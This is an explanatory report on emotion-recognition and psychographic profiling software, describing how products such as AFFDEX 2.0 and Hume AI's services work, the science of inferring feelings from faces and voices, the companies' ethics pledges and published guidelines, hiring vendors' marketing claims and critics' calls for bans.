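# Emotion-recognition and psychographic AI: what the companies say about safety, and what the evidence shows

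## What emotion-recognition and psychographic systems are

Emotion-recognition software assigns emotion labels or scores to a person based on their face, voice, writing, or body signals such as heart rate. Its makers also call it affect recognition or emotion AI. Psychographic profiling estimates a person's personality, values or motives, often from their online activity, to predict or influence their behaviour. Companies have sold one or the other to advertisers, employers, call centres, carmakers and political campaigns.

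Emotion recognition grew out of a branch of computer science named after *Affective Computing*, a book by the engineer Rosalind Picard. Psychographics came from market research, which borrowed its questionnaires from personality psychology. Both use something visible, such as a raised eyebrow or a list of liked pages, to infer something nobody can observe directly, and most arguments about these products concern that inference.

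### From a face to a score

EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), a submission by a US privacy group, describes emotion-recognition systems as working in three steps. They take in the source, extract its key components, and compare those with examples that someone has labelled with an emotion.

AFFDEX 2.0 is a commercial toolkit from the Swedish company Smart Eye, whose engineers have published its design. When a volunteer watches a car advert at home with the webcam on, one neural network finds the face in each frame, and another marks the outer corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the chin, which give the angle of the head. The software then straightens and rescales the face and passes it to two more networks, which score 20 facial movements. Most of these are "action units" from the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue that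 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. For example, AU4 is a lowered brow, AU12 is raised lip corners, and AU24 is lips pressed together. To train the networks, as Bishay, Preston and colleagues explain in *AFFDEX 2.0* (2022), the company collected about 55,000 videos of people in more than 90 countries watching adverts, and trained coders marked the action units in them.

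The toolkit calculates each of seven basic emotions as a weighted sum of its scores for facial movements. For anger, a lowered brow, drooping lip corners and pressed lips raise the total, while a raised brow or a smile lowers it. The weights follow a 1983 manual that pairs combinations of movements with emotions, and nobody asks the volunteers what they feel. Bishay and colleagues report that the networks detect the movements well (0.88 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but they give no accuracy figure for any of the basic emotions. They did test a "confusion" score by checking whether it separated 19 confusing adverts from 21 clear ones. It reached 0.86 on the same scale, though they don't mention holding back separate adverts for the test. Even a perfect result would not show whether a particular viewer who set off the score was confused.

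Most developers rely on people's judgements instead of the manual that AFFDEX uses. They collect faces or recordings, ask raters which emotion each one shows, and train a network to reproduce the ratings. Hume AI, a US company that builds voice and expression models, works this way. Its *Facial expression*, the documentation of a service that the company withdrew in June 2026, shows a sample result for one frame of video. The detector gives a probability of 0.9994 that it has found a face. "Smile" scores 0.91 and AU12 scores 0.82. Joy scores only 0.48 and admiration 0.11, in a list of 48 names that also includes awe, nostalgia and "empathic pain".

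According to Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, a score reflects how likely an average observer would be to use a particular word for the expression, and is "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing". That 0.48 therefore does not mean "48 per cent joyful". Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API* documents the replacement service, which keeps 48 names for faces and has 413 for speech.

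Speech systems analyze a short stretch of audio instead of a video frame. Much of the signal lies in prosody, which Hume AI's *The science behind emotionally intelligent voice AI* defines as the pitch, pace, rhythm, loudness and emphasis of the voice. Hume AI's *The Science of What a Voice Reveals* gives the example of a long pause before "yes", which changes the meaning of the yes. Text systems have only the words. Many of them measure only how emotional the language is, as Mohammad points out in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021), even when their stated aim is to find out what the writer feels.

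### Perceived emotion

Mohammad uses an example to distinguish the different things an emotion-recognition system might try to identify. Sara posts a tweet and Li reads it. What Sara feels, what Li thinks she feels and what she is trying to convey may be different emotions. The tweet is an expression, which anyone can observe, like a smile or a sigh. The emotion is the state Sara is in. Li's judgment of what Sara feels is the *perceived emotion*, and most systems learn to predict judgments like Li's.

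Outside raters' labels are used mostly because they are easier to collect. Raters can label thousands of clips long after the recording, whereas only the speaker can report the feeling, preferably at the time. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) knew of only two sets of recordings in which speakers had rated their own emotions on the scales the study needed. They trained models on podcast speech rated by listeners, then tested them on monologues whose speakers had rated themselves straight afterwards. On their measure of agreement, 1 is perfect and 0 is none. For activation (how calm or excited a person is), the audio model's agreement was 0.48 with outside listeners and 0.03 with the speakers themselves. For valence (how negative or positive the feeling is), the agreement of models using the transcript was about 0.6 with listeners and about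 0.3 with speakers.

The gap was smaller where a language model judged that the content mattered a great deal to the speaker. There, the best agreement with the speaker's own valence rating rose to about 0.8. The researchers checked only a tenth of those judgements by hand, so the figure is provisional, but it suggests that listeners' labels reflect speakers' feelings fairly well in some conversations and are close to useless in others.

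People's own accounts of their emotions also differ from outsiders' accounts in other settings. In the customer-service chats of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), agreement between customers' labels for their own emotions and outside annotators' labels was only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) used an AI model to describe the emotions of people working with a robot. The model's descriptions had a similarity of 0.86 to those of outside observers and, in a second study, 0.69 to participants' own. Participants described their emotions only after the task, so faulty memory may explain part of the difference.

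Some developers aim to predict something other than an onlooker's opinion. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* describes a study in which tens of thousands of people in six countries mimicked facial expressions and said what their own faces meant. A neural network then learned to predict those meanings. The labels still describe copied expressions rather than spontaneous feelings.

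### Construct validity and the three tests of an expression

Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the thing it is named after. A bathroom scale may give consistent readings and still be a poor measure of fitness. Emotion software often has this problem because its outputs are named after emotions they may not capture. AWS's *Emotion*, a documentation page for Amazon's face-analysis service, warns that a person pretending to have a sad face might not be sad, but the output is still called "Emotion" and has values such as HAPPY, SAD and ANGRY.

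*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review by psychologists and computer scientists, describes inferring emotion from a face as a *reverse inference*, such as working out the probability that someone is angry given that they scowl. It sets three tests, besides validity, that a facial configuration must pass before anyone uses it to infer an emotion.

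Reliability means that the expression regularly accompanies the emotion. Someone who opens a welcome letter alone in the kitchen may be delighted and not smile. Specificity means that the expression accompanies only that emotion, but people scowl when they are confused or concentrating as well as when they are angry. *Context Reconsidered*, an article by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, illustrates the problem with a close-up of a woman's face that takes on a different emotional meaning once the reader sees the whole photograph, which shows Serena Williams triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Generalisability means that the link holds across people and settings. Posters for children label a wide-eyed, gasping face as fear, but Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea understand it as a threat.

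A hypothetical example shows why specificity matters so much to a buyer. Suppose an office worker is angry in ten of 100 moments and scowls in four of those ten. The worker also scowls in nine of the other 90 moments, while concentrating on a spreadsheet. A camera that detects every scowl perfectly will raise 13 alerts, and only four will coincide with anger. Better detection of scowls cannot improve that ratio. Information about the situation might, but most commercial systems have none. Ong (2021) notes in *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence* that they usually classify a single face or clip out of context, on the unstated assumption that emotions are distinct natural categories that behaviour alone reveals. Psychologists disagree about how often real faces pass the three tests.

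### From a profile to a message

A psychographic system uses personality scores as its labels. The standard personality model, the Big Five, scores people on openness (appetite for new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). To build a system, a developer recruits volunteers to fill in a personality questionnaire and share digital traces, such as the pages they like or the posts they write. A statistical model then finds which traces go with which scores. If volunteers who follow many party venues tend to score high on extraversion, following a party venue raises a person's estimated extraversion. The developer can then use the model to estimate the extraversion of people who never took the questionnaire.

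Psychographic labels come from people's own questionnaire answers, whereas emotion-recognition labels usually come from an observer. This removes one source of error, but a questionnaire records only how people describe themselves, and a pattern found among volunteers may not hold among a seller's customers.

The remaining steps use the estimate to influence people. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes a framework by the marketing scholars Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who divide the process into gathering personal information, choosing which kind to use, fitting the message to it, and delivering the message. For example, a gym that wants new members might send people with high conscientiousness scores a twelve-week training plan, and people with high extraversion scores a picture of a crowded class. This is called *tailoring*. If the gym also chooses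 who sees an advert at all, it is called *microtargeting*. The gym then compares sign-ups between people who got a matching message and people who got a generic one, and keeps whatever worked.

Generative AI lets a seller cheaply write a separate message for each person, instead of the three or four it once produced. Chatbots are also a new source of data because people confide in them, and Teeny points out that a chatbot could prompt users for details that would help to target them.

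Emotion recognition can be part of the same loop. In its FAQ, Hume AI suggests that customers turn its scores into a sentence, such as one saying that the user sounds calm but a little frustrated, and feed that to a language model. It also suggests adding expression scores to every A/B test (a trial of two versions on two groups of users) to see how much people laugh, sigh or look bored. Customers can then use scores for perceived emotion to shape the next message and to measure how people responded to the last one.

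### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means changing someone's mind by any means, and manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits the person's judgement. A friend who talks you out of buying a car by showing you its repair bills persuades you without manipulating you, while a dealer who invents a rival buyer so that you sign before thinking it over is manipulating you.

Tailoring a message to someone's traits can be manipulative or not. Few people would object to a doctor who starts with the side effects because a patient worries about them. A lender who infers from the same trait that the patient panics easily, and times an offer for the day the rent is due, is exploiting it. The profile is the same in both cases, so a profiler's accuracy does not settle whether a given use of the profile is manipulative.

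### Who sells and who buys

Advertising research is the oldest of the markets described here. Bishay and colleagues mention thousands of commercials that Smart Eye and its subsidiary Affectiva collected with market-research agencies, which hired viewers to watch them. Smart Eye also supplies the car industry, and the AFFDEX paper lists driver monitoring among the uses of facial analysis.

Hume AI's documentation lists routing and monitoring call-centre calls in progress as uses for its live service. The company's current sales page, *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use*, gives the example of a caller who has been on hold for twenty minutes and scores 0.68 for frustration. The page also describes uses in hiring, where the software measures candidates' voices in job interviews and marks moments for closer review, and in sales, where it finds the points at which a call changes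 tone so that a team can coach its staff. Crystal, a US company, makes psychographic sales software that estimates a prospect's personality from a LinkedIn profile and advises the salesperson how to word the approach.

Political campaigns are the best-known market for these systems, though their current use there is the least documented. The standard example is still Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, advertised its personality profiles of voters and closed in 2018. Teeny is concerned about a newer possibility, that an AI tool could take the hundreds of statements a politician may have made and show each voter only the one closest to that voter's values.

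In all these markets, the buyer is seldom the person the software measures. Ong calls the person being measured the "emoter", and separates the developer, who is responsible for whether the software measures what it should, from the operator, who is responsible for what happens with the results. The EU AI Act similarly distinguishes a *provider*, which develops and markets a system, from a *deployer*, which uses it. The job candidate or caller is neither, and may not know that any software is running.

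## What the companies say about ethics and safety

The people whose faces and voices this software measures seldom have a contract with its maker, so beyond their legal protections they depend on what the companies have promised. Hume AI, which has written its promises down at length, set up the Hume Initiative, a nonprofit whose ethics committee drew up rules for "empathic AI", the company's name for any technology designed to respond to cues of emotion. By early 2022, according to Desmond in *Empathic AI Making Headway; Skeptics Abound*, the committee had published its guidelines and Hume AI had promised to follow them in its commercial products.

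### The case for measuring expression

The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* makes the best argument for these products, starting with software people already use. Developers train recommendation algorithms on clicks and viewing time because these are easy to count. But people also click when they are outraged, envious or unable to stop. Someone who watches eleven road-rage videos at one in the morning appears satisfied in the viewing data. If the software could also tell amusement from distress, its developers could train it to stop recommending videos that distress the viewer.

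The Initiative warns against crude versions of this idea, such as showing only funny videos and hiding bad news. It also admits that software could use the same information to tempt people when they are most vulnerable. So whether emotion data protects the late-night viewer depends on what the developer trains the algorithm to do with it.

Hume AI claims only to predict perceived emotion, which is less than the phrase "emotion AI" suggests. In *Can AI "detect" emotions?*, a post on the company's blog, Brooks (2024) argues that AI cannot detect emotions at all. Hume AI gave its raters no definitions of the emotion words, so that the scores would follow ordinary usage.

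Hume AI cites studies of listeners to support its claim about perception. In one, English speakers in the US and India heard the same words spoken in different ways, and both groups distinguished at least 12 of the same emotional meanings. Such studies are the right kind of evidence for this claim because they record what listeners hear.

For some products, the narrow claim to detect how a person sounds is enough. A voice assistant that detects an irritated tone can give a shorter answer, as a polite stranger would, and a wrong guess does the caller very little harm. But a job candidate who sounds nervous to most listeners may lose the job, whether or not the candidate was nervous. Brooks thinks that talk of "detecting" emotions inflates privacy concerns by making people imagine mind-reading. That may be so, but the candidate would still have a complaint if the software judged only how they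 sounded.

Hume AI has not always kept to the narrow claim. Desmond quotes Alan Cowen, its founder and chief executive, telling the *Washington Post* that companies had lacked "objective measures of emotions" and no longer had that excuse. Even Brooks, in a post meant to disown claims about feelings, writes that the laughs and sighs of a film audience give information about how the audience is feeling. That is probably true, since everyone in a cinema is watching the same scene and an observer knows what it is.

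### The six principles

The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* sets out six rules. Under the first, *beneficence*, a developer should release an empathic technology only if its benefits to individuals and society substantially outweigh its costs. These benefits and costs are gains and losses in well-being, so a seller's extra revenue does not count as a benefit. The committee derives the other five rules from this one.

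The most distinctive rule is *emotional primacy*, which forbids developers to treat human emotion as a means to an end. Suppose a shopping app analyses its users' voices and is trained to maximise sales. If people buy more when they sound lonely, the training will favour whatever keeps them sounding lonely, even though no programmer intended that. Under this rule, the developer must use evidence about users' well-being to decide whether to increase or reduce something like laughter or anger, rather than let the algorithm find the level that sells.

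A strict reading of the committee's wording would rule out some of the uses that Hume AI advertises. The company offers its scores to teams that coach salespeople, and a sale is one of the "third party objectives" that worry the committee. On a looser reading, the coaching is fine because a person looks at the scores and no algorithm optimises anything. The strict reading fits the wording better, since the committee also wants algorithms that detect emotional cues to serve only objectives "aligned with well-being".

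Under *scientific legitimacy*, the committee asks developers to back claims about their products with precise, replicable studies of how the products behave over time. Under *inclusivity*, it asks them to test a product on every cultural and demographic group it affects, because a model trained on one group may fail on another and a model trained on everyday behaviour can learn the prejudices in it. The committee holds operators as well as developers responsible for this, so an employer that buys the software cannot leave the testing to the vendor.

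*Transparency* means giving people enough information to decide about a system's use. The committee also asks developers to let the people affected observe and study the system's behaviour, which goes further than most privacy notices. On a natural reading, a caller who is given a frustration score would be able to see it. *Consent* means deploying a system only with the continuing, informed agreement of "the individuals or communities" it affects. The phrase "or communities" weakens this requirement, because nobody speaks for everyone who rings a call centre, and a representative's agreement would not be the same as a caller's own.

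The committee's eleven members include the psychologist Dacher Keltner, a privacy lawyer, a former research director of the rival firm Affectiva, and Desmond Ong, whose distinction between developers and operators appears above. The committee had the expertise for the job but was not independent of Hume AI, because Alan Cowen, the head of the company, is also a member and helped to write the rules for its customers.

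### Testing the effect on well-being

To apply a rule that benefits must outweigh costs, somebody has to measure both. The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* says that before release, a developer should run an experiment, such as an A/B test, to find out whether the algorithm itself raises or lowers well-being. Observing users is not enough, because people who are already doing well may use the product more.

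After release, the developer should keep measuring users' well-being, and should do more as the risk and the number of users grow. If an app is in a low-risk area, is used for less than half an hour a day and has 100 to 1,000 daily users, the developer should track at least one measure of well-being in 20 randomly chosen users each week. An app is high-risk if it is in a sensitive area or people use it for more than an hour a day. For a high-risk app with over a million daily users, the developer should track four measures in 10,000 randomly chosen users every day. Developers of high-risk apps should publish anonymised results once they reach 10,000 daily users.

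These numbers are unusually concrete for a statement of ethics, though the smallest samples could detect only large harms. The committee recommends these sample sizes for routine monitoring and for each arm of an A/B test. The averages of two random groups of 20 people will often differ by 0.3 of a standard deviation by chance, so a product that made its users moderately less happy could easily go undetected. The averages of two groups of 10,000 would rarely differ by more than 0.03.

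The committee ranks measures in three tiers. It puts people's reports of how they feel at the moment in the top tier and user satisfaction in the bottom one, noting that tobacco companies also have satisfied customers. It also warns developers not to maximise cheerfulness, since people who choose a horror film want to be frightened, and asks them to preserve the variety of emotions in a person's life.

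The committee's top tier includes facial expressions, laughter and tone of voice, which it counts as an objective proxy for well-being because software can measure them often and without asking anybody. This is awkward because a customer could meet the minimum standard for a small app using only Hume AI's own scores, which the company says are not a readout of what people feel. The committee advises pairing expression with occasional self-reports, which would mostly solve the problem, but developers who don't would be using the product's own output to test it.

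### Permitted and excluded uses

The Hume Initiative's *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* lists uses that the committee supports under certain conditions and categories that it will never support. AOL's *Are you 80% angry and 2% sad?*, a 2024 newspaper article, describes both lists. The supported uses are numerous and come from fields such as the arts, communication, education and health. The excluded categories are fewer and broader, and include manipulation and deception, with examples such as psychological warfare, deepfakes and "optimising for user engagement".

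The ban on optimising for engagement is the surprising one, because many consumer apps do that. Hume AI suggests that its customers run A/B tests that track expression scores alongside engagement and retention. A developer who uses the scores to catch a version that keeps people hooked and miserable is doing what the committee wants. It is hard to say whether the ban covers a developer who keeps whichever version gets the most laughter and the longest sessions.

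Cowen told AOL by email that Hume AI lets developers deploy an application only if it is on the list of supported uses. This is a much stronger promise than a list of bans, because any new use is forbidden until someone approves it. In *I'm hopeful but wary of "empathic" AI*, a blogger who spoke to a Hume AI product manager in 2024 reported similar assurances that the company checked all usage against its values and required written consent from people who would talk to the AI by phone.

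On an older version of its website, Hume AI listed the principles as company values and described all its work as guided by the Initiative's guidelines. Its current *About* page presents the company as a supplier of data and evaluation for voice AI. The page has one sentence on ethics, in a passage on the philosopher David Hume, and does not mention the Initiative. On its sales page, Hume AI proposes measuring the voices of job candidates but does not mention consent, bias or excluded uses.

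A company can keep a rule without repeating it on every page, so these omissions are weak evidence that the policy has changed. But a recruiter who reads only the sales page will not learn that the principles exist.

### Advice to customers on reading the scores

Hume AI gives developers better guidance in its documentation. Its *Use case guidelines* require every commercial application to follow the Initiative's rules and add four pieces of scientific advice. The most important is never to assume a one-to-one match between an emotional experience and an expression, or to treat a label as a direct inference of how someone feels.

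Hume AI points out that anger sounds different on a football field and on a customer-service call, and tells customers to find out which signals matter in their setting. For example, a call centre that wants to spot callers who are about to cancel should check which combination of scores went with cancelling in a few hundred past calls, rather than rely on the anger score alone. The combination might be mostly tiredness and doubt. Hume AI also advises customers to look beyond the highest-scoring label and to test the application in every population where they use it.

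A customer who followed this advice would avoid the worst mistakes that Barrett and colleagues warn about in their review, but would also have to do most of the scientific work. The call centre in the example has recordings and a record of who cancelled, so it can check whether the scores predict cancellations. An employer who hires three people a year has no comparable data and would have to take the labels at face value, which Hume AI tells customers not to do.

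Hume AI has replaced the service it closed in June 2026 with new Expression APIs. The old service's FAQ ended its advice on using scores by referring customers to the Initiative's ethics guidelines. The introduction to the new APIs refers readers to Hume AI's research, but not to the guidelines.

### Affectiva and Smart Eye

Affectiva, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has been in the business longer. Smart Eye bought it in June 2021 for $73 million. Desmond interviewed Rana el Kaliouby, Smart Eye's deputy chief executive, around the time of the CES trade show in January 2022 and asked about the research that disputes whether faces reveal emotions. El Kaliouby called some of it accurate but simplistic, and said she had rejected the idea that a smile means happiness and a frown sadness as a doctoral student twenty years earlier. In her view, some of Affectiva's competitors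 still held that idea.

El Kaliouby's defence is that context determines which inferences are safe. If a driver's eyes close, she said, it is safe to infer that the driver is falling asleep, though the same inference would not hold everywhere. She said software should also consider how long an expression lasts and what the driver's hands are doing. She estimated that a general-purpose emotion recogniser gets a developer 70 per cent of the way and that the rest is work on the particular application, which is why the company concentrated on cars.

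This is a reasonable answer to the critics, but it concedes a good deal to them. If an expression means something only in a known setting, this answer doesn't defend a general-purpose service that scores any face from anywhere. Smart Eye's published toolkit, AFFDEX 2.0, also falls short of the approach el Kaliouby described. She called a fixation on six basic emotions naive, but the toolkit calculates seven basic emotions as fixed sums of facial movements.

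El Kaliouby also said that Affectiva would not work on security and surveillance, and had turned business down, because the technology was not ready "to make sure you do it right". Affectiva could therefore drop this refusal once it decides that the technology is ready. Hume's committee, by contrast, says it will never support the uses on its excluded list.

### The twelve guidelines from Microsoft researchers

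The most detailed advice for developers comes from *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications* (Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues, 2021), which proposed twelve guidelines. Seven of its nine authors worked at Microsoft, which was selling emotion recognition at the time, and another was Rosalind Picard, who wrote *Affective Computing*. They searched the web for commercial uses of emotion recognition and found them in market research, hiring and staff monitoring, transport, security, education and mental health.

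Their criticism is blunter than anything in Hume AI's material. Most emotion-recognition services, they wrote, do not disclose the data used to train and check them, and many do not distinguish a feeling from an expression or from an onlooker's impression. The experts who know a system's limits usually have no control over how customers use it. A description written for a harmless use, such as sorting films by mood, is then reused unchanged for a dangerous one.

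The guidelines fall into four groups of three:

- **Communication.** Developers should not treat predictions as the truth about what someone feels. They should describe the system in specific terms that its users understand, and be open about its purpose and limits.
- **Consent.** People, including bystanders, should opt in before any measurement starts. They should be able to explain in their own words what they have agreed to, and to refuse without losing access to anything important.
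- **Calibration.** The training data should represent the people the system will measure, and developers should report results separately for each demographic group. The models should allow for individual differences, and users should be able to correct the system.
- **Contingency.** People should be able to review and delete their measurements, and to complain anonymously to somebody accountable. The system should recognise when it meets data unlike what its developers trained it on.

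The consent principle from Hume's committee gives people a right not to use a technology that is bad for them. The guidelines by Hernandez and colleagues add that people must not lose an opportunity by refusing. If a job applicant can avoid emotion analysis only by dropping out of the process, taking part counts as consent under a loose reading of Hume's principle, but not under the guidelines. Hernandez and colleagues admit that the balance of power this requires is hard to guarantee in hiring and exam monitoring. They suggest using the software for something else, for example to help interviewers conduct better interviews instead of to select candidates.

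Some of their practical advice is to show users what a system detects instead of what it infers. A stress-management app could report a change in heart rate and leave the user to decide what it means. Car software could report "closed eyes" instead of "drowsiness", and a picture library could tag a "downturned mouth" instead of a "sad person". Where a system can't avoid emotion words, they suggest labels such as "perceived sadness".

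The car example contradicts el Kaliouby's, who was willing to infer sleep from closed eyes. The difference matters little for an alarm, since a driver whose eyes have been shut for two seconds needs alerting whatever the cause. It matters more if the car keeps a log, which an employer or insurer might see. Recording "drowsy" instead of "eyes closed, 2.1 seconds" excludes other explanations, such as a sneeze or a coughing fit.

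They also recommend leaving consequential decisions to an expert who has the time and knowledge of the situation to overrule the software, and who is accountable for the result. They warn that such experts may still defer to the software. The paper does not test the guidelines on a product, so it is unclear whether a company could satisfy all twelve and still have something to sell.

### The claims side by side

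The table compares these three positions on the subjects that come up most often in debate about the industry. The middle column is based on one interview, which is a much more limited source than a written policy, so a blank there is not evidence of what Smart Eye does or doesn't do.

| Subject | The Hume Initiative and Hume AI | Rana el Kaliouby of Smart Eye, in Desmond | Hernandez and colleagues |
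|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Continuing informed consent from the people or communities affected | – | Opt-in before any measurement, and no penalty for refusing |
| Privacy | People who opt in can see how and why a system processes their data | – | Private by default, with a right to review and delete |
| Human review | Scores mark moments in an interview for closer review | – | An accountable expert with time to overrule the system |
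| Bias testing | Tests on every group that a product affects | 11.9 million face videos from 90 countries | Representative data, and separate results for each group |
| Excluded uses | Manipulation, deception, optimising for engagement | Security and surveillance | None by name, but hiring and exam monitoring are hard cases |
| Scientific grounding | Scores predict how people would describe an expression | Expressions need context, timing and several signals | No prediction counts as the truth about a feeling |

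The entries on bias differ more than they seem to. Training on a large and varied collection of faces makes fair results more likely, but it doesn't show that the results are fair. A model trained on millions of videos can still do worse for older women than for young men, and the only way to find out is to compare its results for the two groups. Hume's committee and the Microsoft researchers both ask for that comparison.

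Hume AI, el Kaliouby and the Microsoft researchers all reject the idea that a particular facial expression always means a particular emotion. This somewhat weakens the best-known criticism of the industry, since they already accept its main point. They disagree about the remedy. Hume AI redefines what it measures, el Kaliouby narrows the setting, and the Microsoft researchers would often remove the emotion word.

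### What hiring vendors promise employers

People made these statements while thinking about ethics, and marketing copy gives a different picture. In *Values in Emotion Artificial Intelligence Hiring Services*, Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) at the University of Michigan analysed the websites of 229 companies that sold emotion AI for recruitment, to find out which problems the companies claimed to solve and which values they appealed to.

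The team began by searching Crunchbase, a directory of start-ups, for terms such as "emotion recognition" and "affect detection", but the search missed vendors they already knew about. Retorio, for example, described its product as "behavioral analytics AI" that revealed candidates' "soft skills". The researchers offer two explanations. Employers tried to read workers' inner states long before computers, and vendors may still use the older vocabulary. Vendors may also be avoiding a label that had brought bad publicity to HireVue, a video-interview company.

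The team therefore listed 3,195 vendors of human-resources software from Crunchbase and three software-review sites, and four researchers reviewed their websites by hand. They kept any English-language vendor that offered to inform hiring decisions and claimed to infer emotions or related states. This left 229 vendors, about 7 per cent, and the team saved their websites between May and July 2021. Three of the researchers then coded the text line by line, met weekly to settle differences, and grouped the codes into themes.

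According to Roemmich and colleagues, the vendors presented emotion AI as the solution to three problems: inaccurate hiring decisions, candidates who do not fit the organisation, and candidates who are not authentic. They most often promised accuracy. ZappyHire, which sells AI-assisted video interviews, offered to improve an employer's hiring accuracy by 72 per cent by analysing candidates' "personal traits". Emotion recognition overlaps with psychographic profiling here, since the product analyses a recorded interview and gives the employer a judgement about personality.

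In their marketing, vendors equated accuracy with objective, unbiased and intelligent hiring. Roemmich and colleagues noted that by "objective" the vendors meant that the software assessed every candidate by the same automatic procedure, not that its inferences about emotion were correct. A procedure can be the same for every candidate and still use criteria that are irrelevant to the job.

The researchers also describe how vendors invoked the ideals of data-driven decisions, continuous improvement, precision, loyalty and stability to make the products attractive. Employers want all five from their workforce or processes. Behind these ideals, the team identified a picture of the technology as all-seeing, all-powerful and all-knowing, with the vendors presenting its adoption almost as a moral duty. The Hume principles start from the well-being of the person measured, whereas the hiring vendors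 address the buyer.

That picture of the technology is the researchers' interpretation, and another team might have described the same websites less dramatically. The researchers did not calculate how often the coders agreed, because they considered interpreting the claims part of the method. The study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of promises vendors made than of how many vendors made each one. The researchers also admit that some of the 229 may not have used emotion AI at all, since they relied on the vendors' own claims. The websites date from 2021, before the EU AI Act and before chatbots changed the industry.

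Earlier work on hiring software in general, summarised by Roemmich and colleagues, found that claims about bias were mostly vague. Vendors seldom explained how they had chosen their data or validated their models, and few discussed their legal duties. Vendors that gave details tended to say they tested outcomes for different groups and removed any input that correlated with a protected characteristic and produced a gap between groups. This can reduce disparities in who gets through, but it does not help a candidate whom the software has misread.

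### Which claims an outsider could check

The statements in this section differ greatly in how easy they are to test. Hume AI's central scientific claim, that its scores predict how people would describe an expression, is among the easiest. A researcher can buy access, play a few hundred recordings to new listeners from several countries, and compare their descriptions with the scores. The same recordings would show whether the match is worse for some accents or age groups. The company invites such a comparison by advertising its performance against human judgement.

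Investigators can also test the ban on inferring feelings. They can't see what a recruiter is thinking, but they can ask to see the screens and reports the recruiter receives. If these describe a candidate as "anxious", the customer has ignored the guidelines, regardless of what is in the documentation.

ZappyHire's 72 per cent figure looks like the most precise claim but is harder to test. Nobody could check it without knowing what counts as an accurate hire, how many the employer was making before, and who counted them. If an accurate hire is one who stays for a year, an employer that goes from 50 such hires in 100 to 86 has improved by 72 per cent, and so has one that goes from 5 to about 9.

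Promises about excluded uses are easier to disprove than to confirm. One contract with a border agency would show that Affectiva had dropped its refusal to work on surveillance, but outsiders could not prove that it had kept that refusal. Cowen's statement that Hume AI deploys only supported uses is a little easier to check, because an outsider who had the list of supported uses and knew a customer's product could compare the two. However, only Hume AI knows who all its customers are. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) also bans several kinds of deception, though only as a term of its contracts.

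Other commitments depend on records that a company could publish. The clearest case is the committee's standards for well-being, under which a high-risk app with 10,000 daily users should have a public set of anonymised results that a journalist could ask for. The duty to run an experiment before release would produce similar records, as would the Microsoft researchers' requirement to report performance for each demographic group. If a company says it has done these things but shows no figures, outsiders have no reason to believe it.

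The rest are statements of intent. Three of the Initiative's six principles end with an instruction that developers "should strive" to do something, and no evidence could show that a company had failed to strive. The requirement that benefits "substantially outweigh" costs has a similar weakness. The committee says how to measure well-being, but not how large a gain is substantial or how to weigh a small gain for a thousand callers against the loss of one caller's job, so two honest developers could assess the same interview software and reach opposite conclusions. The committee derives every other principle from this one, so the hardest cases depend on the developer's own judgement.

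## What the critics say

Critics make three objections to these products: that the software does not measure what vendors claim it does, that it works well enough to manipulate people, and that it does harm whether or not it is accurate. Many critics hold more than one of these views, but each needs different evidence, and a vendor who answers one may not have answered the others.

### Software that does not measure emotion

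*AI Now Report 2018* (2018), from the AI Now Institute at New York University, compared affect recognition to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, and called for strict limits on the technology. *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) called for a ban on its use in hiring and other decisions that shape people's lives. The report found "little to no evidence that these new affect-recognition products have any scientific validity" (quoted in Inavate's *NYU report calls for strict curbs on AI emotion-detection software*). According to the AI Now Institute's *Researchers criticize AI software that predicts emotions*, the ban was the institute's top priority because there was still time to stop the technology spreading.

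Kate Crawford, the first author of the 2019 report, later helped turn the objection into a legal argument. Dincer and Crawford (2022), in *Comments of the Knowing Machines Research Project*, asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, to prohibit commercial emotion recognition. US law forbids deceptive business practices, and the commission counts businesses as consumers. So an employer that pays for software that "recognises anger" is also a victim of deception if the claim has no scientific support. Dincer and Crawford rely mainly on the review by Barrett and colleagues but also cite Paul Ekman, whose catalogue of facial movements many of the products use. Ekman has accused the companies of "making claims for things there is no evidence for".

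Dincer and Crawford's appendix lists the marketing claims of 15 companies. SmileML, for example, advertised emotion recognition as "an Exact Science". They found disclaimers from only two of the companies, Amazon and Noldus, the maker of the face-analysis software FaceReader. Despite Amazon's disclaimer, an Amazon article aimed at banks showed a face with percentages for "Happy" and "Surprised".

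Vendors usually reply that they measure expressions, not feelings. That answers the scientific complaint if they tell buyers this as clearly as they tell critics. Hume AI now says so in its documentation, although Dincer and Crawford found no disclaimer from the company in 2022.

The other common reply is that human judges are worse. The hiring vendor Retorio called its models "blind to age, gender, or skin color". Dincer and Crawford answer that reading character from faces is a bad method whether people or software do it, and that tests have found racial bias in the software too.

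The vendors are right that interviewers often misjudge nervous people, and that nobody can test an interviewer for bias on 10,000 faces. But most of the vendors' systems learn from human ratings, so they can absorb the raters' prejudices. These systems also spread mistakes more widely than a single interviewer does, because a candidate whom a popular product misreads may fail at every company that uses it.

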